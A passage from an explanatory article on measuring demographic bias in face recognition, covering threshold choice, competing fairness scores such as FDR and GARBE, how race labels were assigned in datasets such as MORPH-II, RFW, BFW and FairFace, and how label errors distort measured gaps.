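Krishnapriya and colleagues also tested whether picture quality explained the results. Just over 48% of the African-American images and just over 57% of the Caucasian ones passed an automated check against the International Civil Aviation Organization's passport-photo guidelines. Brightness was apparently the main reason for the difference. Using only the images that passed made the matchers more accurate and slightly narrowed the ROC gaps for COTS-A and VGG. The researchers concluded that quality did not account for the difference in scores.

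### Accuracy with a separate threshold for each group

Papers that use RFW usually report each group's accuracy at the threshold that classifies the most pairs correctly for that group. In the invented example, the best thresholds are 0.40 for X and 0.30 for Y. Both groups then score 99.87%, so the gap disappears.

In August 2026, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* reported that most papers still measure gaps this way, despite the recommendation in ISO/IEC 19795-10. Its experiments show how much the two approaches' results can differ. The researchers trained a smaller and a larger network with ArcFace, a common training method, tested both on RFW, and scored the gaps with the Gini coefficient (higher means less equal).

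| ArcFace model on RFW | Average accuracy, own thresholds | Standard deviation of accuracy between groups | Gini of FMR, one threshold | Gini of FNMR, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 95.43% | 0.93 points | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Larger network | 95.99% | 0.67 points | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Judged by accuracy, the larger network is fairer. At a single threshold, it is less fair on both kinds of error.

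The FMR scores call for caution because they seem to rest on very few errors. All the FMR Gini scores that the paper gives for RFW lie within 0.001 of an odd multiple of 1/33, as they would if eleven false matches were divided among four groups of equal size. If so, the score would rise from 0.64 to 0.88 if just two or three false matches moved from one group to another. The FNMR scores are more reliable, since about a quarter of all genuine pairs fell below the threshold. The finding does not depend on the eleven false matches, because the larger network also had higher Gini scores for both errors when the researchers ran the same trained models on BFW and the test set of VGGFace2.

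One of the methods they compared, score normalisation, adjusts the similarity scores after the network has produced them. With the smaller network, it cut the FMR Gini from 0.64 to 0.58 and the FNMR Gini from 0.13 to 0.11 but did not change the accuracy figures. This is probably for the same reason as in the invented example, where adding 0.10 to all of Y's scores would close both gaps at a shared threshold but would also raise Y's best threshold by 0.10, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Per-group accuracy therefore cannot measure this kind of improvement or the kind of bias it removes.

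RFW accuracy is also measured at a much looser threshold than most systems use. The smaller network classified 95% of RFW pairs correctly at thresholds chosen for accuracy, but rejected 26% of genuine pairs at the strict single threshold. RFW's impostor pairs are also deliberately difficult. A two-point gap in RFW accuracy therefore cannot be compared with a two-point gap in FNMR from a fixed-threshold test, and the group with the worst result may differ between the two tests.

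Group-specific accuracy would be a sensible measure for a system that switched thresholds by race. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel object that such a system treats people differently because of their race, which may be unethical, and that it would have to work out each person's group before comparing any faces. That step makes its own mistakes, possibly more for some groups than for others.

### Whose faces set a shared threshold

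Even a single threshold for everyone depends on whose faces are used to set it. Testers usually choose a target FMR and find the score at which a collection of impostor pairs reaches it.

Suppose a tester wants an overall FMR of 0.135% from the invented matcher. In one dataset, half the impostor pairs come from group X and half from group Y. In another, a tenth come from X.

| Impostor pairs | Threshold | FMR, X | FMR, Y | FNMR, X | FNMR, Y |
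|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half X, half Y | 0.379 | 0.26% | 0.008% | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| One-tenth X, nine-tenths Y | 0.334 | 0.97% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.39% |

Group X's FMR is nearly four times as high in the second dataset as in the first, and group Y's FNMR is less than a third as high, although the datasets differ only in their mix of groups. The matcher and the faces in each group are the same.

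Two tests "at an FMR of 0.1%" may therefore use quite different thresholds. A tester comparing datasets can set a score threshold on one and reuse it on the other, as Grother and colleagues did from mugshots to application photos. This shows what an installed system would do if it was given new photographs. The tester can instead set a new threshold on each dataset, as Öztürk and colleagues did. That keeps the overall FMR comparable, but the mix of groups in each dataset can then affect the result.

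De Freitas Pereira and Marcel also set a new threshold on each dataset, using pairs from all groups and keeping those pairs out of the test. They ran a pretrained ArcFace matcher on MORPH and on MEDS II, a small dataset from NIST. Both tests covered only men, and the MEDS II test had just 223. The table shows the FMR for each group under their race labels.

| Target FMR | MEDS II Black | MEDS II White | MORPH Asian | MORPH Hispanic | MORPH Black | MORPH White |
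|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.2% | 10.6% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Black men had a higher FMR than White men on both datasets and at both thresholds, so this ranking persisted with a fixed matcher. The size of the gap depended on the threshold. On MEDS II, the ratio between the two groups rose from about 1.5 to about 3 when the target fell from 10% to 1%. The invented matcher shows the same pattern, with X's FMR 17 times Y's at a threshold of 0.30 and 43 times at 0.40. This happens because a small shift between two bell curves makes the greatest proportional difference far out in their tails.

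Hispanic men on MORPH went from the second-highest FMR at the looser threshold to the lowest at the stricter one. That reversal may be partly due to chance, since the difference between 0.5% and 0.8% is small. Both targets are far looser than those in operational tests. NIST sets its thresholds for an overall FMR of 0.003% or 0.001%, and these two datasets produced almost no false matches to compare at targets that strict.

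### Turning the gaps into one score

A buyer choosing between dozens of matchers may want a single fairness score for each. Researchers have proposed several, and most combine the gap in FMR with the gap in FNMR, using a weight α between 0 and 1 to set how much the FMR gap counts.

The Inequity Rate, which NIST scientists proposed, combines the max-min ratios (highest rate divided by lowest) for the two errors:

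Inequity Rate = (highest FMR ÷ lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR ÷ lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

Equal error rates give a score of 1, and there is no upper limit. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which de Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed, uses differences:

FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

Here 1 is the best score and 0 the worst. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, introduced a third score, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE):

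GARBE = α × Gini(FMR) + (1 − α) × Gini(FNMR)

It runs from 0, the best score, to 1. With two groups, the version of the Gini coefficient they use equals the difference between the two rates divided by their sum.

For the invented matcher at a threshold of 0.40, with α set to 0.5, the FMR ratio is 43 and the FNMR ratio is 17. The Inequity Rate is the square root of their product, about 26.8. The differences are 0.0013 for FMR and 0.0214 for FNMR, so the FDR is 1 − (0.5 × 0.0013 + 0.5 × 0.0214) = 0.989, close to its best value of 1. The Gini coefficients are 0.954 and 0.888, and GARBE is their average, 0.921, close to its worst value of 1.

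The scores use different scales and, more importantly, do not always give the same answer about which of two systems is fairer. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold to 0.50.

| | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR, X and Y | 0.135% and 0.0032% | 0.0032% and 0.00003% | |
| FNMR, X and Y | 0.135% and 2.28% | 2.28% and 15.9% | |
| Ratio of FMRs | 43 | 110 | Less fair |
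| Ratio of FNMRs | 17 | 7 | Fairer |
| Inequity Rate | 26.8 | 27.8 | Slightly less fair |
| FDR | 0.989 | 0.932 | Less fair |
| GARBE | 0.921 | 0.866 | Fairer |

GARBE improves because the ratio between the FNMRs has shrunk. But the system now rejects nearly 16% of genuine attempts by group Y, and the difference between the groups has grown from 2 percentage points to almost 14. For a system that controls a door, the FDR is the more useful measure here.

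The three combined scores also don't show which group does worse. Each score is identical at thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40, although group X has the lower accuracy at 0.30 and group Y has the lower accuracy at 0.40.

### How the scores behave on real matchers

Howard and colleagues calculated the three scores for the 126 algorithms in NIST's 2019 mugshot tests, using error rates for eight groups defined by race and sex. They found that false matches have very little effect on the FDR, because they are so rare that the differences in FMR are much smaller than those in FNMR. With α at 0.5, more than 95% of the algorithms had an FDR between 0.9 and 1. α had to reach 0.99 before false matches typically contributed half of the measured unfairness. In the invented example, false matches contribute about 6% at a threshold of 0.40.

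This undermines the advice that came with the score. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel suggest a low α for a bank whose cash machines verify customers' faces, where equal rejection rates might matter most, and a high α for border control, where false matches are critical. A border agency that chose an α of 0.8 would reasonably think that false matches dominated the score, when it would still mostly reflect false non-matches.

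The Inequity Rate avoids that problem because ratios put both errors on similar scales. It ranged from 2.4 to 26.4 among the 126 algorithms, so the gap in the invented example is slightly wider than any of those. The measure works poorly when errors are few, and if one group has no errors of a given type, the ratio requires division by zero. ArcFace's results on MORPH and MEDS II include many FMRs of zero, so they would have no usable Inequity Rate at strict thresholds.

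GARBE can handle a group with no errors, as long as some other group has some. It ranged from about 0.17 to 0.62. Howard and colleagues judged it the best of the three because it met all their criteria for a score that people can interpret, but they had devised both the criteria and the score. They also warn that its value depends on how testers divide people into groups. In their example, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two adds their errors, which leaves two groups with 10 each and a coefficient of zero. If the figures were error rates of 5%, 5% and 10% instead, the merged group would still have a rate of 5%, and the coefficient would rise to 0.33. A Gini score for RFW's four groups therefore cannot be compared directly with one for BFW's groups, which are split by both ethnicity and gender.

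Howard and colleagues do not recommend choosing a matcher by GARBE alone. They compared algorithms on both GARBE and overall FNMR and discarded every one that another beat on both measures, which cut the 126 candidates to nine. Among the most accurate of those, didiglobalface-001 had an overall FNMR of about 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, while intellifusion-001 had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37. A buyer choosing between them has to decide whether the lower GARBE is worth the extra false non-matches.

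The choice of threshold can also change which matcher scores better. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel averaged the FDR over a range of thresholds for four matchers on MORPH. A commercial matcher came last, with 0.81, and ResNet-50 came second, with 0.93. But the commercial matcher's low average came mostly from very loose thresholds, where the target FMR was 10% or 1%. At targets of 0.1% and below, its FDR was at least 0.99, while ResNet-50's gaps in FNMR grew substantially. A buyer who needed a strict threshold but relied on the average would have rejected the better of the two.

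*Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) addresses this dependence on the threshold by proposing measures that compare the groups' score distributions directly. Such a measure could detect the shift of 0.10 between groups X and Y without using a threshold. An operator could not use it to determine how many people from each group the system would reject, so it can only complement the error rates.

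Other fairness metrics disagree too. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, a study from Fime, a company that tests payment and transport technology, evaluated 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. Different metrics led to different conclusions, and the right choice depended on the type of bias being assessed. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, says this work by Fime and academic partners shows that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. The invented example is consistent with that, since the FDR would reflect the growing gap in rejections at a threshold of 0.50 but would barely change if X's false matches multiplied.

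The August 2026 paper took its Gini coefficient from the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, but Öztürk and colleagues note that the standard calls for differences and ratios in FMR and FNMR and does not prescribe any single score. The Gini coefficient is therefore better understood as one accepted measure of fairness than as the official one.

NIST's demographics page reports FMR and FNMR separately because their relative importance depends heavily on the application. Its FMR table also compares East Africa, East Asia and South Asia individually with Eastern Europe, which preserves the direction of each gap. However, combining the page's FMR and FNMR figures into an Inequity Rate or GARBE would be misleading, because no single system setting produced both. The FMRs come from high-quality portraits at a threshold set for an overall FMR of 0.003%, and the FNMRs come from airport photographs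 at a stricter threshold, set for 0.001%.

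## How people in the datasets were given a race label

Every gap reported so far required first sorting the people in the photographs into groups. Depending on the dataset, a person's race label comes from a police record, a listed nationality, an annotator's judgement, a classifier's output or the person's own declaration. These sources can give the same person different labels, so a group's error rate may differ between two datasets partly because the same label covers different kinds of people in each.

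### Police records in MORPH-II

The 2008 non-commercial release of MORPH, known as MORPH-II, contains 55,134 mugshots of 13,617 people, taken between 2003 and late 2007. Each entry has one of five race codes: Black, White, Asian, Hispanic or Other. Researchers sometimes rename the codes. Krishnapriya and colleagues write "African-American" and "Caucasian" for "Black" and "White", while De Freitas Pereira and Marcel keep the original terms.

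It is not entirely clear who decided each person's race. In *MORPH-II*, a paper on the dataset's errors, Bingham, Yip and colleagues (2017) cite a local police department's explanation that people report most mugshot data about themselves and that technology helps to verify it. This explanation covers the record as a whole, so a particular person may have stated their race, or an officer may have judged it by eye. The labels are best treated as administrative, and probably self-reported in many cases.

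Bingham and colleagues looked for people whose entries contradicted each other. Of the 13,160 people with more than one entry, 33 (0.25%) had more than one race code. Dates of birth were much less reliable, and 1,779 people had contradictory ones. The check could not cover the 457 people with a single entry, and it would miss any mistake that the police repeated at every arrest.

Asian and Hispanic people accounted for most of the misclassifications. MORPH-II has only about 600 people in those two groups. If they made up even half of the 33 people with contradictory codes, nearly 3% of the Asian and Hispanic people had such codes, more than ten times the overall rate.

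The team then corrected inconsistent race codes. If most of a person's images had one code, they applied it to the rest, as with someone coded White in 24 images and Black in one. Otherwise, researchers who had studied guidance on perceiving race judged the face, paying attention to the eyes and nose rather than skin tone. They put people they could not classify into Other, which MORPH-II also uses for people who identify as mixed race. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (Yip, Bingham and colleagues, 2018) lists 11 images recoded by majority, 22 recoded by perception and 33 moved to Other. A few labels in the corrected version therefore reflect how researchers perceived a face rather than the police record.

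Krishnapriya and colleagues checked their copy of MORPH-II and found its data highly accurate. They corrected entries for 92 images, including one changed from Caucasian to African-American and one changed the other way, and dropped three as too ambiguous. So known label errors are rare among the dataset's Black and White people. The Asian category is a much weaker basis for any claim because it has only 49 men and six women.

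### News photographs in LFWA+

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) consists of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. An extended version, LFWA+, adds descriptive labels. Four of these are for race, and *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) treats them as White, Black, Asian and Indian.

Published accounts conflict on how LFW's descriptive labels were made. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) say in a footnote to *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* that users did the labelling. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports that Liu and colleagues took values already attached to LFW and automatically converted them into 40 yes-or-no labels per image.

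LFWA+'s race labels probably have a different origin from its other 40 labels. According to *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017), those 40 labels cover the same attributes as the labels of CelebA, a celebrity dataset, and CelebA has no race labels. A larger set of 73 attributes for LFW does include race. Majumdar, Chhabra and colleagues used that set in *Subgroup Invariant Perturbation for Unbiased Pre-Trained Model Prediction* (2021). Each image in it has an intensity value for every attribute, with positive values counted as "yes" and negative values as "no". Kärkkäinen and Joo list the race labels of PubFig, another dataset with 73 attributes, as model predictions. A program probably produced LFWA+'s race labels too, but this is an inference from similar datasets.

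Cutting a scale at zero gives a borderline face the same label as an obvious one, and it gives no race label to a face whose race values are all negative. Majumdar and colleagues counted 9,830 images in a group they call light-skinned and 560 in a group they call dark-skinned. The other 2,843 images are in neither group.

By LFWA+'s labels, only 4% of the photographs show dark-skinned people. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) estimates that LFW is 14.0% African, 13.2% Asian and 2.9% Indian. "Dark-skinned" and "African" are not the same category, but the second figure is more than three times the first for the same collection. Either LFWA+'s labels miss many Black faces or the 14.0% estimate is too high.

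A different extension, confusingly called LFW+, has human labels. Three crowd workers judged each face, and the majority decided its race.

### Competing labels for VGGFace2

VGGFace2 contains about 3.3 million photographs from Google Image Search and came without race labels. Several research groups have since added their own.

VMER, one of the datasets that Hong and colleagues used for training, has manual labels in four categories for all of VGGFace2. They report that VMER's creators chose human annotators because ethnicity classifiers had generalised poorly to racially diverse photographs. MAAD-Face's labels come from neural-network classifiers instead.

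Another automatic method relies on FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo's dataset of 108,501 faces, most of them from Flickr. The dataset has seven race labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers judged each face, and it received a label if at least two of them agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if there was still no agreed label. They then trained a model on the labeled faces and rechecked by hand every face for which the model's prediction differed from the workers' label.

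A classifier trained on FairFace can predict a race for each of a person's photographs in VGGFace2, and the most common prediction becomes that person's label. This vote removes errors that vary from photograph to photograph. If a classifier choosing between two categories is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 photographs is right about 98% of the time. But if something about a person's face makes the classifier wrong on most of their photographs, the person gets the wrong label.

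Labeling errors are likely for some groups. Across three outside collections of photographs, the FairFace classifier agreed with crowd workers on an average of 92.8% of White faces and 81.5% of Black faces, but only 61.1% of Indian, 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino faces.

Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, avoided race categories altogether. They labelled phenotype, meaning visible physical traits, for everyone in RFW and in VGGFace2's test set. A single annotator looked at several photographs of each person and recorded six traits:

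- skin type, on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale from lightest to darkest
- eyelids (monolid or other)
- nose (wide or narrow)
- lips (full or small)
- hair type (straight, wavy, curly or bald)
- hair colour (red, blonde, brown, black or grey)

The annotator took 10 to 20 seconds per person and covered 11,654 people in 12 days.

The same person in VGGFace2 can therefore belong to different groups in different studies. For a Brazilian footballer with light brown skin and curly hair, for example, a VMER annotator would have to choose between African American and Caucasian Latin, though the player may not think of himself as either. A FairFace classifier might label him Latino, Black or Middle Eastern. Yucer and colleagues' annotator would record his skin type and hair without assigning a race.

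### BFW, RFW and UFPR-PEs

BFW contains 25 photographs of each of 800 people from VGGFace2, with 200 people in each of its four groups. Its creators used pre-trained ethnicity classifiers to sort people into those groups. VMER covers all of VGGFace2, so everyone in BFW also has a VMER label from a human annotator, and the two labels may differ.

RFW draws on MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity dataset. Wang and colleagues labeled people as Asian or Indian using the nationality listed in Freebase, an online database, and as Caucasian or African using race estimates from Face++, a commercial face analysis service. They kept a person only if Face++ estimated the same race for most of that person's photographs, and they checked some low-confidence images by hand.

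As a result, RFW's groups probably differ in how varied their members look. The nationality rule could put an Indian celebrity whom most observers would take for East Asian in the Indian group. It also misses emigrants' descendants, such as an American actor with Indian parents. The Face++ rule removes people whose appearance the software has trouble classifying, so the African and Caucasian groups probably contain fewer people whose race is ambiguous from their appearance.

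*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Brazilian dataset of the same name, built from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians. The race labels are the politicians' own declarations in official election records. They follow the Brazilian census categories of race or colour, which the paper lists as white, black, *parda*, yellow and indigenous. In the 2022 census, *parda* was the largest group, at 45.3% of the population, followed by white at 43.5% and black at 10.2%.

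Diano and colleagues leave *parda* untranslated because English terms such as "mixed-race" imply mixed ancestry. The Brazilian category is based on a person's appearance and how society perceives them, so two people of the same descent can legitimately declare different categories. Self-declaration avoids annotators' guesses, but Diano and colleagues warn that electoral quotas and public funding rules may influence what politicians declare.

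### Which categories correspond

The table compares how each set of labels came about. RFW has two rows because its groups have different sources.

| Labels | Who appears | Who or what assigned the label | Main known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | People under arrest | Police records, mostly self-reported | Contradictory codes for 33 people; very few Asians |
| LFWA+ | People in the news | Probably a classifier | Uncertain origin; few non-White faces |
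| VMER | People in VGGFace2 | Human annotators | Forces everyone into four groups |
| MAAD-Face | People in VGGFace2 | Neural-network classifiers | Can repeat classifier errors |
| FairFace vote | People in VGGFace2 | Classifier, then majority vote | Poor on Latino and Southeast Asian faces |
| Yucer phenotypes | VGGFace2 test set and RFW | One annotator | No second opinion |
| BFW | 800 people from VGGFace2 | Ethnicity classifiers | Can repeat classifier errors |
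| RFW Asian, Indian | Celebrities | Nationality in Freebase | Nationality is not race |
| RFW African, Caucasian | Celebrities | Face++, with some manual checks | Drops people who confuse the software |
| UFPR-PEs | Brazilian politicians | The politicians themselves | Quotas and funding may affect answers |

The next table places the closest race categories side by side. It leaves out MAAD-Face and the phenotype labels.

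| Labels | Nearest to Black | Nearest to East Asian | Nearest to South Asian | Nearest to White | No clear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | Black | Asian | None | White | Hispanic, Other |
| LFWA+ | Black | Asian | Indian | White | |
| VMER | African American | East Asian | Asian Indian | Caucasian Latin | |
| FairFace vote | Black | East Asian | Indian | White | Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino |
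| BFW | Black | Asian | Indian | White | |
| RFW | African | Asian | Indian | Caucasian | |
| UFPR-PEs | Black | Yellow | None | White | *Parda*, indigenous |

A researcher can combine FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups to approximate BFW's Asian group, but cannot divide BFW's group to match FairFace's two without labelling its people again. VMER's Caucasian Latin group has the same problem, because it combines people who would fall under White in FairFace with people who would fall under Latino.

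None of the other datasets has a category that works as a match for *parda*. Counting *parda* people as Black would make more than half of Brazil's population Black, and counting them as White would make nearly nine-tenths White. Labelling them mixed-race would replace a judgement about their appearance with a claim about their ancestry.

The label "Indian" means different things in BFW and RFW. In BFW, a classifier labeled the person Indian based on appearance, while in RFW, a database lists the person's nationality as Indian. Geradts's tests on the two datasets therefore differed in the meaning of "Indian" as well as in the photographs.

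### How well the labels agree

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether datasets with similar names for racial categories use similar rules to assign people to them. They reasoned that a classifier trained on a dataset's race labels would learn the rules behind them. If classifiers trained on different datasets labeled the same face differently, that would point to differences between the datasets.

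Khan and Fu used BFW, RFW, FairFace and LAOFIW, another dataset with race labels, and reduced the labels in all four to Black, White, Asian and South Asian. All the faces had the same alignment and scale. They trained a separate race classifier on 80% of each dataset, kept the rest for testing, and ran every classifier on all four datasets. The table shows how often each classifier's predictions matched each dataset's labels.

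| Trained on | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

When classifiers trained on one dataset's race labels were tested on other datasets, they disagreed with the labels there on 19% to 28% of faces on average. Guessing among four equally common groups would be wrong 75% of the time, so the datasets' labels have much in common. Agreement dropped most for the classifier trained on BFW, perhaps because its training data included only 800 people.

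Those disagreements could come from conflicting labelling rules or simply from unfamiliar faces. To tell the two apart, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, with no person in more than one part of BFW or RFW, and trained a classifier on each. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If classifiers agreed 85% of the time and chance alone would produce 25% agreement, κ would be (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.80. A κ score is hard to interpret on its own, so Khan and Fu mostly compare the scores with each other.

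Classifiers trained on separate thirds of one dataset usually agreed more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets, even though they had less training data. On BFW's faces, for example, the three RFW classifiers had a κ of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the four classifiers trained on different datasets. The exception was LAOFIW, whose three classifiers agreed less than those four on every other dataset's faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the other datasets each have consistent labeling rules, but that these rules conflict with each other.

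The experiment supports that conclusion but does not prove it. Photographs from one dataset also share sources and styles, which could lead its three classifiers to make similar mistakes even if all the annotators had followed the same rules. Software assigned the labels in BFW and half of RFW. Those labels may be easier for a new classifier to reproduce than human judgements, which would make the datasets look more consistent than they are.

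The agreement among the four original classifiers also varied by category:

| κ by labelled category | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

On average, Black was the most consistent category and White the least. FairFace had the lowest score in every row, possibly because its Flickr photographs show a wider range of people.

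Khan and Fu next asked whether the classifiers disagreed about random photographs or mostly about particular people. They used the several photographs of each person in BFW and RFW to calculate the share of the four classifiers' predictions that matched that person's most common label. Someone with 25 photographs receives 100 predictions, and if 90 of them are White, the person's score is 0.9. Every category had many people with high scores but also a substantial number with low ones. The classifiers thus disagreed repeatedly about particular people, which is when a majority vote helps least.

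### What a consistent label can hide

A category can have high agreement without representing everyone it is supposed to cover. Khan and Fu suspected that the Black category was consistent because the datasets included a narrow range of Black people. To test this, they chose eight ethnic groups, two geographically distant ones from each broad region. They collected photographs of these groups by hand, using pictures of public figures, festivals and travel subjects, and ran the four classifiers on them.

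| Region | More consistent group | κ | Less consistent group | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |

The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans and Icelanders but often disagreed about Filipinos and Sardinians. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the datasets encode stereotypes, in which some ethnic groups fit a category's typical face and others do not. To explain the difference between Gambians and Ethiopians, they suggest that the datasets may rely heavily on photographs from the United States, where most people of African descent have West or Central African ancestry.

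Khan and Fu selected the photographs themselves, and each group had only 27 to 49, so the exact scores could easily change with another sample. But the differences within each region are large and in the direction that the stereotype explanation predicts.

Error rates can differ widely within a broad race category, as they did between Somali and Nigerian faces in NIST's 2019 study. Testing on a dataset with few East Africans in its Black category could therefore miss the worst errors, even if the labels seemed excellent and every race category had the same number of people.

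### The race classifier trained on LFWA+

Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained the same type of network on LFWA+ and on FairFace, then tested both classifiers on 5,000 faces from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela. Crowd workers had labelled the test faces by race. The LFWA+ classifier got 96.5% of White faces right but only 28.3% of Black faces. The FairFace classifier got 89.9% of White faces and 69.5% of Black faces right. These results are easy to misread as a measure of label quality.

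Bad labels in LFWA+ could produce this result, but so could its shortage of Black faces. By Majumdar and colleagues' count, 95% of the images in the two groups show light-skinned faces. Learning to recognise the smaller group would therefore improve a network's accuracy on such data only a little, even if every label were correct.

The amount of training data does not explain the difference. A classifier trained on only 9,000 FairFace images labelled 75.6% of Black faces correctly, averaged over this test and two others, compared with 39.5% for the LFWA+ classifier. But that smaller training set differed from LFWA+ in racial mix, photographs and labelling method. Crowd workers labelled both FairFace and the test faces, which may have favoured the FairFace classifier.

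The LFWA+ classifier got 86.6% of non-White faces right on LFWA+'s own test images, so the dataset's labels are fairly consistent. But a program's labels can be consistently wrong. To separate the effects of label quality and racial mix, researchers could train one classifier on LFWA+ images relabeled by crowd workers and another on FairFace images selected to match LFWA+'s racial mix. If relabeling greatly improved accuracy on Black faces, label quality would be a large part of the problem.

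### Self-declared race, perceived race or phenotype

The best kind of label depends on what a tester wants to know. A government agency that must show a system treats racial groups equally has good reason to ask people how they identify. Self-declared labels don't depend on a stranger's guess, and they can match the categories in census or employment records. But a matcher receives only a face, and two people who look alike may declare different races. The same person may also answer differently in another country or on a form with different consequences. Self-declaration is also impractical for datasets of web photographs whose subjects never agreed to take part.

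Labels based on perceived race can be assigned to any photograph. They also record how others see a person's race, which often affects how that person is treated and which self-declared labels may miss. Khan and Fu cite that argument from Hanna and colleagues, who hold that researchers cannot simply ignore racial categories. However, perceptions vary with the observer's own background, and earlier studies found that observers agreed less about people who were neither White nor Black. Annotators may also respond to clothing or setting, which are absent when a matcher is given only a tightly cropped face. Using a classifier instead of an annotator makes the labels repeatable, but any bias in the classifier's training labels affects every person it labels.

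Phenotype labels describe traits in the photograph, so they can help a developer find out why a matcher fails. They also let researchers study appearance without publishing a guess about someone's ethnic origin, which is sensitive information. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that skin colour alone is a poor substitute for race because it changes with lighting, varies within groups and hardly distinguishes East Asian from White faces. The other five traits that Yucer and colleagues label partly address this problem.

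To test the approach, Yucer and colleagues ran two matchers on difficult pairs from RFW, comparing people only with others who shared a trait. With a matcher trained on VGGFace2, accuracy was 90.7% for wide noses and 92.9% for narrow ones, and 88.3% for monolid eyes and 89.9% for other eyes. By skin type, accuracy was 96.2% for type 2, 89.9% for type 4 and 93.8% for type 6, the darkest. Dividing people only into lighter and darker would have hidden the fact that accuracy did not decline steadily as skin darkened.

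Yucer and colleagues also found that accuracy varied more between phenotype groups than between RFW's four race groups, and concluded that race labels hide bias. Some of that extra variation may be chance, because their combinations of traits produced more than 40 groups, several of which each had less than 0.5% of the test data, and results vary more by chance in small groups. Phenotype results also cannot show whether a system disadvantages Black people as a group, because no combination of nose, lips, hair and skin type corresponds exactly to the people who identify, or whom others identify, as Black.

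## How wrong or mismatched labels change the measured gap

Suppose a matcher's false non-match rate (FNMR) is 4% for group A and 1% for group B. One in ten of the people labelled A really belongs to B, and one in five of those labelled B really belongs to A. A tester would measure 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.7% for A and 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6% for B. The gap falls from 3 percentage points to 2.1, although the matcher and the photographs are the same. (A person's "true" group here means the one they belong to under whatever definition the tester has chosen, such as self-declared race.)

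### Two groups with random label errors

Let e_A and e_B be the true error rates for groups A and B. Let p be the purity of label A, meaning the share of people labelled A who belong to A, and let q be the purity of label B.

measured A = p·e_A + (1 − p)·e_B

measured B = (1 − q)·e_A + q·e_B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (e_A − e_B)

In the example, p + q − 1 is 0.7, so the measured gap is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The measured gap shrinks but keeps its sign as long as p + q is above 1. At 1, the labels carry no information and the gap vanishes. Below 1, the labels are worse than random and the ranking reverses.

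A label's purity depends on the sizes of the groups as well as the annotator's accuracy. If an annotator labels 90% of each group correctly and the groups are equal in size, both labels are 90% pure, and a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.4. In a dataset of 900 people from A and 100 from B, the same annotator labels 90 people from each group as B, so that label is only 50% pure and the gap appears as 1.5 points. Two datasets can therefore show different gaps for the same matcher even if the same person labelled both with equal accuracy.

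If the contradictory police codes found in MORPH-II were its only label errors, and were random, then by the formula they would shrink its measured gap between Black and White people by only about 1%.

### How the ranking can reverse

When a dataset has three groups, random label errors can reverse the ranking of two of them even if most labels are right. Suppose the true error rates are 4% for group A, 3% for B and 1% for C. Of the people labelled A, 60% are actually A and 40% are C. Of those labelled B, 95% are actually B and 5% are A. The measured error rates would then be 2.8% for A and 3.05% for B, so B would appear to have the higher rate.

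measured A = 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.8%

measured B = 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 4% = 3.05%

B now appears to do worse than A, although p + q is 1.55. The two-group formula doesn't apply because some people labeled A are from a third group, which has far fewer errors than A or B.

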